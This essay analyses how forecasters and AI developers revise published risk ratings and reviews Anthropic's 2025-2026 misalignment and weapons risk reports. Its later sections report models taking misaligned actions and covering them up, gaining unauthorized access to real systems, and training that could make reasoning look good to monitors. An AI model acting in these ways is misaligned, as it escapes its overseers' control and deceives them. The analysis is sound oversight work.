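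*Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) states that the center's staff still regard continuity as necessary for public confidence. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested a version of that belief in three experiments with nearly 700 students, reported in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. The students advised schools on whether to close for snow on Wednesday, using one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. They rated their trust on a six-point scale before and after learning how much snow fell.

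Changing the forecast reduced trust, but less than being wrong did. In the first experiment, students gave an average trust rating of 3.25 to forecasts that changed and turned out right, and 2.96 to forecasts that stayed the same and turned out wrong. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, and in the third it was too small to rule out chance. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

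Readers of AI risk reports seldom learn the outcome, so the ratings students gave before learning it are more relevant. Inconsistent forecasts lowered those ratings by 0.14 to 0.32 points across the three experiments. Students also relied mostly on the second forecast, which suggests they understood that it replaced the first. The participants were psychology students making low-stakes decisions about snow, and a company revising a claim about its own product may face more suspicion than a weather service. Still, the penalty was small enough that a developer should want better evidence before slowing a revision to protect its credibility.

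Waiting to revise an estimate can also damage trust. In October 2016, forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington State. By late Friday an extreme storm was clearly becoming less likely, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the warning for Saturday. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

A lagging estimate also does more harm when the next one is further away. A hurricane forecaster who waits for one more round of evidence delays the revision by six hours. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and it may release a new model in that time.

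Readers also should not take steadiness as a sign of accuracy. In *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from three weather centers' models for the 2019 to 2021 seasons and found no link between how much the forecasts changed from one run to the next and how accurate they were. They also found that a five-day forecast of a storm's position typically moves 80 to 90 kilometers sideways when the model runs again twelve hours later. Someone who knows this is less likely to mistake an ordinary change for a blunder. AI developers have not published anything comparable for their ratings.

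### Overreacting to single results

People can also revise their estimates too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data. The paper notes that much of the research on belief revision used highly informative evidence, whereas people often face a stream of weak signals.

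In the sabotage example, suppose one odd transcript is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The estimate should rise from 5% to just under 6%. An assessor who finds the transcript disturbing and publishes 10% will probably have to lower the estimate later, and readers will see an avoidable reversal. Evidence 20 times as likely if the danger is real should raise the estimate from 5% to 51%, but the same assessor may hesitate and stop at 25%.

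If AI developers also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, telling them to revise more boldly would help with strong evidence and do harm with weak evidence. This pattern would be easy to miss, because the two errors partly cancel and an assessor who makes both could show almost no correlation between revisions. To separate the errors, a developer would have to record how strong it thought each piece of evidence was, and do so before settling on the new rating. Corporate incentives can also make revisions predictable, as when managers talk down earnings forecasts so that they can beat them, and a statistical test that detects predictable revisions can't identify the cause.

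### Testing verbal risk ratings

None of these tests works on the words "very low" and "low" alone. As with the taxiing aircraft's risk category, a rating can stay the same while the estimate behind it rises. A rating can also exaggerate a small change. If "low" began at 10%, a move from 9.9% to 10.1% would look important because the rating would change. To use the tests, developers would have to give a number or narrow range with each rating and specify the event and period it covers.

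AI risk reports would also have to keep estimating the same thing. An economist who revises a forecast of next year's inflation is still predicting the same figure. A new AI risk report usually covers new models, so the rating can rise because the models became more dangerous, even if the developer judged the old ones correctly. For a fair comparison, each report would have to include a new estimate for the models in the previous one. If Anthropic had done this in August 2026, readers could have seen how much of the increase in its misalignment rating came from new models and how much from a changed view of the old ones.

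The regression used by Coibion and Gorodnichenko requires outcomes as well as estimates, while the tests of Nordhaus and of Augenblick and Rabin require only the series of estimates. Waiting for enough catastrophes to calculate an average error would be unacceptable, so developers would have to forecast smaller events that they can check within months, such as whether the next model will pass a certain hacking exercise or how many serious incidents monitoring will find. The results would show whether the same people tend to revise their forecasts too little, though accurate forecasts of these events would not prove that the catastrophe estimate is right.

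That series has to be long. Four reports contain three revisions, which make only two pairs of consecutive revisions, and a correlation calculated from two pairs is always +1 or −1 unless a value repeats. A habit of moving halfway produces a correlation of about 0.5 between one revision and the next. By a standard calculation, an outsider would need around 29 pairs, or 31 reports, for an 80% chance of detecting it. At Anthropic's pace, that would take about eight to fifteen years. Estimates of rare dangers would probably take longer, because most of the revisions are tiny and a few are huge.

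A short run of revisions can easily mislead. In the earlier example, where the incident has a 40% or a 10% chance of occurring between reports, there is a 63% chance that it will not occur in any of four consecutive periods. An assessor who follows Bayes' rule would then lower the estimate four times in a row, from 5% to about 1%. To a suspicious reader, this looks just like a company easing its rating down.

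Publishing more often would help less than in proportion to the number of reports. *Serial correlation of tropical cyclone track and intensity forecasts* (2021) cites earlier studies which found that only every other hurricane track forecast was independent of the others, even when forecasters issued them 12 or 24 hours apart. Monthly AI risk reports that mostly reuse the same tests would have the same weakness, and so would several ratings within one report. Researchers would learn faster from dozens of small numerical forecasts on separate questions, collected from several developers and outside evaluators.

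## How readers judge a change of position

Most readers judge each revision as it appears, rather than waiting a decade to see whether a developer revises its ratings too slowly, and developers know this. A developer that expects to look incompetent or evasive if it changes a rating has a reason to keep the old one, even without anchoring. Economists have modeled this fear, and psychologists and political scientists have tested how people react to a change of mind, mostly using politicians and scientists as examples.

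### Why an expert might refuse to move

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, a large adjustment suggests that the manager has good information, so the manager adjusts too much. Later, a large adjustment would suggest that the earlier information was poor, so the manager adjusts too little. If AI developers behave the same way, they will make bold claims in their first risk reports and become reluctant to revise them.

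Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, modeled when an expert would knowingly stick to a view that is probably wrong. The expert chooses between two answers, then chooses again. Strong experts know the right answer from the start, while weak experts get an unreliable hint before each choice. Observers see only the choices, and since a strong expert never has a reason to switch, anyone who switches must be weak.

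Suppose a weak expert's first hint, which is right 60% of the time, points to "safe", and the second, which is right 75% of the time, points to "unsafe". By Bayes' rule, the chance that "safe" is correct is now one in three. Switching would double the expert's chance of being right, but it would also reveal the expert as weak. In general, the expert sticks to the old answer if

α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of experts who are strong, β is how much a reputation for strength is worth compared with being right, and l is the chance that the old answer is correct. Here l is one third. If half of all experts are strong, a weak one will stay with "safe" as long as reputation matters at least two thirds as much as accuracy.

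In an experiment in Bonn, Falk and Zimmermann showed 64 people two texts, one after the other, and asked them to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. Everyone knew that the two totals were the same. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators for a further task, and earned more if the one they chose was accurate. They saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters chose the more consistent one.

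The estimators had expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group of 72 people who were not competing to be picked. In that group, consistent people were also more accurate. Among the estimators competing to be picked, consistency was not significantly linked to accuracy, presumably because the less able ones had matched their second answer to their first. Falk and Zimmermann, who published the work as *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), stressed that consistency does go with skill. The experiment also suggests that the link can disappear when people have something to gain from looking consistent.

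A constant risk rating is weaker evidence of an assessor's skill than a constant count of the e's in a text, though readers may still reward it. The danger from a developer's models changes, unlike the number of e's, so an able assessor would have to change the rating from time to time.

### What a revision implies about candor

Readers also want to know whether a publisher is candid, meaning it reports bad findings when it has them. Suppose candid developers raise a risk rating in 30% of their reports and concealing ones in 5%, and a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. If this developer raises its rating, the reader should increase the probability that it is candid from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%.

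Suppose instead that the developer makes a convenient revision, such as loosening a threshold shortly before a release. Candid developers sometimes do this too, because some thresholds are badly set. If such a revision appears in 20% of candid developers' reports and 40% of those of concealing developers, the reader's belief that the developer is candid should fall to 33%. The table adds two more cases, also with invented figures.

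| What the reader sees | Candid developers | Concealing developers | Belief in candor, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating raised | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Rating not raised | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| Convenient revision | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Rating raised, after concealing developers start to imitate | 30% | 20% | 60% |

A report with no increase lowers the reader's belief only a little, but four consecutive reports without one would lower it from 50% to 23%. The last row shows the problem from the letter-counting experiment. If readers reward developers for raising ratings, developers that conceal information will start raising some too, probably where it hurts them least, and readers should then be less impressed by an increase.

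A developer might also raise a rating and loosen a threshold in the same report. If the two decisions were unrelated, the reader's estimate would be 75%. But they may well be related, because a developer with something to hide could raise the rating to draw attention away from the looser threshold.

How readers judge a revision depends heavily on how much they already trusted the developer. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the developer was being candid should move to 40% after it raises a risk rating, and someone who started at 90% should move to 98%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first reader still thinks the developer is probably concealing something. One honest revision is therefore unlikely to win over a developer's critics.

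### Politicians who change position

The political scientists Mike Tomz and Robert Van Houweling asked people to read two candidates' past and present positions on abortion and on taxes for wealthy Americans, then choose a candidate. On average, consistent candidates won 57% of the vote and inconsistent ones 43%, according to the Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, an account of a talk by Van Houweling.

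Voters also doubted that candidates who had changed position meant it. When a candidate had always favored higher taxes on the rich, 84% of voters believed he would try to raise them. When he had previously wanted to cut them, only 54% did, and another 36% expected him to leave taxes alone. This is close to a loss of credibility as defined here, because voters were less willing to rely on what the candidate said next.

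Changing position could still help a candidate if the new position was popular enough. About 63% of Americans wanted higher taxes on the rich and 7% wanted lower ones. If both candidates had started on the unpopular side, the one who switched gained 15 points. That candidate would have gained about 43 points if voters had cared only about current positions.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty for changing position varies. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) found that it depended on the issue and faded over time. *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) tested six versions of a story about asylum policy on 2,694 people. Participants thought less of a politician who dropped a campaign position after taking office, and more of one who kept it. An explanation can reduce the penalty,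 according to *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison, 2017), partly by persuading voters that the new position is right and partly by changing what they believe about the politician's motive.

In some experiments, politicians lost support when they changed position, while in others, voters forgave a change that brought the politician closer to their own view (Meijers and Dassonneville, 2026, *Who accepts party policy change?*). To separate these two effects, Meijers and Dassonneville asked more than 12,000 people in five European countries whether parties should be able to change their positions at all, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The median answer was 4 in Germany, Poland and Spain, and 5 in the Netherlands and the UK.

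People who followed politics closely, or who thought experts should have more say in government, were more accepting of parties changing position, while people with populist attitudes were less accepting. Asked to explain in their own words why parties change, opponents tended to describe opportunism, while supporters described a need to adapt. The survey measured attitudes to change in general, and someone who accepts that parties may change can still punish a particular party for doing it.

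### People who give way to evidence

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied cases where evidence alone could show that a position was wrong, which it can't do for a tax policy because that is partly a matter of taste. They began with a contest in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched to investors, who sometimes presented facts that contradicted the pitch. The odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times as high for the 20 entrepreneurs who backed down as for the other 64.

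John and colleagues say that entrepreneurs who backed down were 5.87 times more likely to advance to the final, which overstates the difference. Twenty-two people reached the final, and the published figures fit only one split: 11 of the 20 who backed down (55%) and 11 of the 64 who didn't (17%). Those who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to advance. The comparison is also weak because some of the 64 may never have faced a fact that warranted backing down, and those who did back down may have been better entrepreneurs in other respects.

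An experiment with 311 online participants avoided that weakness. They read a story in which an expert pointed out that an entrepreneur had left labor costs out of his profit projection, which should have been 5% lower. The entrepreneur either corrected the figure or insisted that he was right. On a seven-point scale, support for letting him advance averaged 4.95 if he corrected it and 3.45 if he didn't, a difference of about one standard deviation. Participants also found him more intelligent when he corrected the figure (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65).

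Which impression matters more depends on the job. Another 186 participants chose between two candidates, one of whom had changed position in a debate because of contrary evidence. For an engineering job, 73% preferred that candidate, but only 49% did for a job as a motivational speaker. John and colleagues also found that the advantage of changing position reversed when the dispute was about opinion, and observers thought the person who held firm showed better judgment.

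These results call for caution because Francesca Gino, one of the four co-authors, has faced allegations, which she denies, of data fabrication in other papers. Fortune (2023) described the allegations and the earlier retraction of a 2012 paper she co-wrote. Six researchers then started Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in 138 of her papers came from. According to The Harvard Crimson (2023), they wrote to 143 of her co-authors and requested the raw data whenever a co-author confirmed that Gino had helped collect it or wasn't sure whether she had. The project publishes the co-authors' statements without judging the papers.

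Gino declined to take part in the Many Co-Authors Project. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, she objected that the project had no way to check what co-authors said and could let them blame her for their own flawed studies. None of this shows a fault in the entrepreneur studies, and John and colleagues posted their data online. But the allegations are a reason not to rely on these studies alone, and researchers with no connection to Gino found something similar among scientists.

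### Scientists who admit error

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults about a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result. Participants rated X's ability and ethics, then rated X again after each of eight possible outcomes. The table shows how much the ratings changed after four of these outcomes, in standard deviations.

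| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated it, got a different result and published that | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated it, got a different result and dismissed that | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Ebersole and colleagues asked people to judge a hypothetical researcher, X. X gained as much in perceived ability from publishing a failed attempt to repeat their own result as from being proved right, and gained more in perceived ethics. If someone else found the problem, X's reputation still improved when X accepted that the result might be wrong or investigated why the two studies differed, and suffered most when X criticized the other study. X's response mattered more than who found the problem. Surveys of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers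 gave similar results, although the researchers were more forgiving when X moved on to other work.

When X announced a follow-up study, participants became slightly more confident in the original finding, even though they never learned how the follow-up turned out. This should worry readers of risk reports, because a developer could raise their confidence in the same way by announcing an investigation and never publishing the outcome.

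The scenarios were only a few sentences long, and Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that real cases are messier. For example, criticizing a critic could be reasonable if the critic has a conflict of interest. Participants also compared the good and bad responses one after another, with nothing at stake, which makes it easy to endorse an ideal.

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another lab had failed to reproduce a well-known finding. The original scientist then posted online either that he or she seemed to have been wrong or that the effect was still real, and each participant saw only one version. On a five-point scale where higher means a worse reputation, scientists judging a colleague gave an average of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after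 a denial, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

Most of that benefit concerned the disputed finding. Suspicion of the scientist's other work was only slightly lower after an admission (2.05 against 2.27), and the gap was too small to rule out chance. Suspicion of other work is the measure that matters most to a publisher that wants readers to rely on its next claim, but the evidence on it is weak.

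The scientists expected worse treatment than they gave. Those who imagined their own finding had failed predicted a score of 2.87, while those judging a colleague gave 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists exaggerate the damage. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) disputes this, arguing that the data show only that researchers are worried, and that the worry may be justified. Participants judging a colleague also reported their own opinion, while those imagining their own failure predicted other people's, so some of the gap could come from participants believing they are fairer than their peers.

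Citation records show how scientists treat colleagues who retract a paper. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, compared such authors' earlier papers with closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched ones, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found an average drop of 10% in citations to earlier work. Eminent scientists lost more than others, but only if the retraction involved fraud or misconduct.

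Scientists may be forgiving people who report their own errors because the mistakes were honest, rather than because they confessed. People who commit fraud seldom report themselves, so most self-reported errors are honest ones. The comparison can't fully separate the two explanations, but it suggests that a publisher who reports its own honest error has little to fear. Some medical journals now make this easier by letting authors replace a retracted paper with a corrected one.

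### Reversed projections during the pandemic

Epidemiologists had to revise their COVID-19 projections in public. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June of that year. They found that playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise short-term support for policies based on it, but a later reversal could cancel that gain or even reduce trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty also carried a risk, because in some contexts it eroded trust immediately.

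A publisher may lose a little credibility by stating its uncertainty at the start, but it risks losing more if it leaves the uncertainty out and later changes its position. An AI developer that expects to revise a rating every few months will probably face that later loss, so it has more reason than most to state its uncertainty early.

*Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a study of news and social media in Ireland, describes people's frustration when scientists contradicted themselves or changed their advice, for instance on face coverings. Many articles softened this by explaining that all scientific knowledge is provisional. The study analyzed what people published and did not measure their trust, so it does not show how well these explanations worked.

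### A publisher with something to sell

Most of the apparent conflict between the experiments on politicians and on scientists comes from what people were judging. John and colleagues found that giving way looks intelligent in a dispute about facts and weak in a dispute about opinion. A risk rating is a claim about facts, so readers should judge a correction or an update much as they judge a scientist who admits an error. A promise is closer to a campaign position, because people rely on it when they decide what to do. A developer that withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause, should expect to be treated more like a politician. A redefined threshold is partly a technical judgment and partly a promise, so readers could reasonably take it either way.

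Studies of both voters and scientists found that how someone responds to a problem affects how they are judged. Voters are more forgiving when given a convincing reason, and scientists think better of a colleague who accepts contrary evidence than of one who fights it. In the experiments, who found the problem mattered less. Retraction records suggest otherwise, but they don't separate the effect of self-reporting from that of honesty.

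The studies offer less evidence than they seem to about whether the direction of a change affects how readers judge it. The political experiments varied whether a change pleased the voter, but none of the studies varied whether a correction helped or hurt the person making it. The entrepreneur who backed down had to lower his own profit forecast, and nobody tested one who discovered, just as sincerely, that his profits would be higher.

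For a company, the most important case is a revision that serves its own interests. Researcher X had nothing to sell, but a developer that lowers a risk rating may be able to release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. Readers may not give such a revision the goodwill they showed Researcher X, even if the developer cites new evidence in the same words. Investors have a similar problem when a company restates its accounts, because the people explaining the error also gain from making it seem minor.

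Raising a rating doesn't always hurt a developer either. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. If concealing developers raise ratings for that reason, the 5% in the first row of the table is too low, and readers should change their view less than that figure suggests. A higher rating is better evidence of candor if the developer also delays a release or pays for new safeguards.

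Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply with eight versions of a short news story in which an AI company revises a risk rating. The versions would vary whether the rating goes up or down, whether the company or an outsider found the problem, and whether the revision allows a profitable release. About 350 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for any one of these factors. Detecting a difference of that size between two effects would take about 1,400 participants, for example to test whether a profitable release damages credibility more when the rating goes down. Participants should also rate how far they would rely on the company's next report, because Fetterman and Sassenberg's results suggest that people can forgive an error without becoming much more willing to trust what comes next.

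## Raising a published risk rating: Anthropic's reports of 2026

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic repeatedly rated the risk that misaligned models would sabotage important work. Of the four ratings in the table, the first three are some form of "very low" and the last, from August, is "low". In the August report, the company also revised its February rating of another danger from "very low" to "low". The change to the sabotage rating was mostly an update, while the revision of the February rating was a correction.

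| Date | Document | Main models | Misalignment or sabotage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Risk update on one model | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

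### From the pilot to the first Risk Report

Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot as practice for reports that Anthropic's scaling policy might later require. Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on evidence from before August 20 of that year, when it sent a draft to an internal team and to METR. It then edited the draft in response to their comments, but only to clarify how things had stood, and added no new safeguards. This was sensible because if Anthropic had added a safeguard during the review, the published report would have described a different situation from the one the reviewers assessed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the conclusion to cover future models within a stated scope.

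A second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered sabotage as one of four dangers. The company rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated both sabotage and the risk of someone making known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

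Just below these ratings, Anthropic wrote that all four risks were low, although it had rated three of them "very low". It was using "low" both as a level on its scale and as an everyday word for "not high". This makes it harder to work out, six months later, which ratings have risen.

### METR's two reviews of one report

Readers of the pilot saw only the version that Anthropic had already edited. With the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR began to show the stages of revision. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and, separately, a version it received on March 3, which contained changes Anthropic had not yet made to the public report. METR expected the public report to eventually resemble the March version in content, if not word for word. It promised a further review if the published changes differed from that version in ways that affected its opinion.

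METR did the same in May for the automated-research section of the February Risk Report. It advised relying on the original review, although the updated one is closer to what the public will eventually read. The original is more useful to readers who want to judge how far to trust Anthropic's next report, because it shows how good this one was before an outsider corrected it. The finished text combines the work of the company and its reviewer, who may not review the next report.

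The drawbacks of this method are that for a while METR is describing a document outsiders cannot check, and that readers have to keep track of up to four texts.

### The staff survey

METR's main request to Anthropic in May was to correct a miscount in its survey of 16 employees, which had counted a missing answer as a "no". Five of the initial answers did not rule out that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic sent follow-up messages before reporting that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

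Following up is reasonable when people may have misread a question. But following up only with those who gave the worrying answer will identify only people who overrated the model, not those who underrated it. Employees who are contacted again may also guess which answer the company wants. A fairer check would have asked some of the people who said no the same follow-up question.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest was "below 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same option as someone who thought the idea absurd. Fifteen people who put it at 45% would have produced the result that Anthropic reported, even though a 45% chance is not very low.

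METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found a gap in the surrounding argument, because Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could speed research up substantially, and dangerously, well before that. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

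Correcting the count did not solve these problems. In its updated review, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It agreed with the report's conclusion but still thought the report did not adequately support it. A developer could therefore fix every error a reviewer lists and still have a weak case.

### Updates between reports, and reviews of old ones

Because a new model can arrive in the three to six months between reports, Anthropic's policy also provides for off-cycle updates on the risks of individual models. Anthropic refined its approach to these updates in version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026.

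Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April, between the two Risk Reports. It disclosed that earlier versions of the model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases had covered them up. Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It kept the rating at "very low" but commented that the risk was higher than for previous models. The comment was useful because readers could see from it that the risk was rising, even though the label did not change between October 2025 and August 2026.

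The policy also requires Risk Reports to include reviews of past decisions, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In February Anthropic said future reports would address key decisions and its progress on safeguards since the previous report.

It is easier for a company to review a past decision than a past risk rating, because it can fairly conclude that the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. To re-rate an old risk, the company has to say whether its published claim was true.

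### Why misalignment went from "very low" to "low"

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14, the category with the raised rating is the first autonomy threat model, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) misidentifies it as "Threat Model 2" and describes it as covering smaller hazards. In February, Anthropic had judged the category's potential impact nearly as big as that of the other dangers it prioritizes.

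Anthropic based the August rating on eight claims. It argued, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about causes little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It was less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It also argued that people or safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if something went wrong.

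Anthropic said these arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it published a rating of "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web concluded that Anthropic had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence.

That distinction is weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. If a run of embarrassing incidents raises the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 21 in 10,000, even though the argument hasn't changed. The incidents affect the risk estimate because they are evidence about whether the argument is sound. Anthropic's higher rating may therefore have been the right estimate, though Anthropic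 presented it as caution.

People inside Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the rating. This came out because the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In its review, which Anthropic printed in the report, the model described the decision as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. It judged the section candid on the whole, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic accepted its criticisms as fair and published without expanding on them. The review took 24 minutes and was hardly independent, since Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. Still, a company trying only to look sure of itself would have cut the remark about the dispute.

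Mowshowitz thought "low" was the lowest rating Anthropic could justify, and leaned toward "medium". He had expected stronger arguments, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He also noticed that in one of the eight claims, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic uses that claim to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of the rest of the analysis, so the inconsistency may be only in the wording. Strict definitions of the ratings would make this easy to settle, but Mowshowitz doubts that they exist.

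### How much of the increase was an update

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The Risk Report officially covers the period to July 15, so Anthropic could have left these disclosures for the next report. It deserves credit for including them in this one.

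But some of the relevant facts were older than the February report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a further batch of them. When staff gathered transcripts to share with METR, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. So when Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, it did not know that a version of the model had got into someone else's system only weeks earlier.

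If Anthropic had known in February about the break-in, it might still have given the same rating. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Breaking into a system it believed was a practice target is weaker evidence of bad intentions than breaking into one it knew was real. But Anthropic should have been able to make that judgment in February, and to that extent the old rating also needs to be checked to see whether it should be corrected.

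The change from three incidents to four is plainly a correction, and Anthropic explained it well. It said it had relied on a quick search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The August report contains other facts of this sort. For instance, Anthropic had accidentally let the models' written reasoning influence their scores during training. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The error affected 0.2% of the relevant training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February argument drew partly on how faithful the model's reasoning was. An error rate of 0.2% is probably too small to undermine that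 argument, but readers in February could not judge that for themselves.

While raising the rating, Anthropic more quietly narrowed the category it covered. In February the category was called "sabotage", and Anthropic's description of it included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August it was called "misalignment", and according to Mowshowitz it explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The increase might have been larger under the February definition, but the difference may be slight because the February analysis also concentrated on dangerous goals.

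The higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown in development, as Axios reported at the time. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but this does little about the risk that went up. Its own staff use the model heavily, and Anthropic claimed in its August report that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. The changes to security and training that Anthropic described at the end of August are more relevant to that risk.

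### Correcting the February weapons rating

Anthropic's February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons depended partly on the filters that were off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its rating of the risk as it stood in February from "very low" to "low". Some accounts call this a downgrade, which is confusing because the risk rating went up while the company's assessment of its own safety went down.

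This is a correction because the gap already existed in February, even though Anthropic learned about it only after publishing. The gap was in the company's own systems and did not depend on a new model or an outside discovery.

Anthropic then tried to find out whether anyone had exploited it. According to The Next Web, the company ran a model over everything people had typed during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams accounted for 757 and deliberate safety testing for another 378, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

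That is decent evidence, but even with nothing found in a random sample of 30, the rate among the rest could be as high as about one in ten. The sample also doesn't cover transcripts that the model failed to flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

Anthropic raised the rating mainly because the discovery made it think it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". In a safety case, this would be a failure of decomposition, because the company had divided the problem into a list of places where filters had to run, and the list was incomplete. Finding one missing item is a reason to doubt the whole list, even if the omission did no harm.

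The same doubt should also apply to the misalignment rating, which depends on monitoring running where Anthropic thinks it does. Mowshowitz similarly says that the retroactive change makes it harder to defend "very low" for misalignment. Anthropic's policy now lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report, which could look for more gaps, but the Trust had not asked for one as of August.

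### METR's review of October 2026

METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

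Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

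The last point damages the rating's credibility most. If the methods would have produced "low" in either case, readers learn little from the rating beyond what they could infer from the models' limited abilities. Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for the rating with each new model, so Anthropic can't apply the August rating to the next generation without better support.

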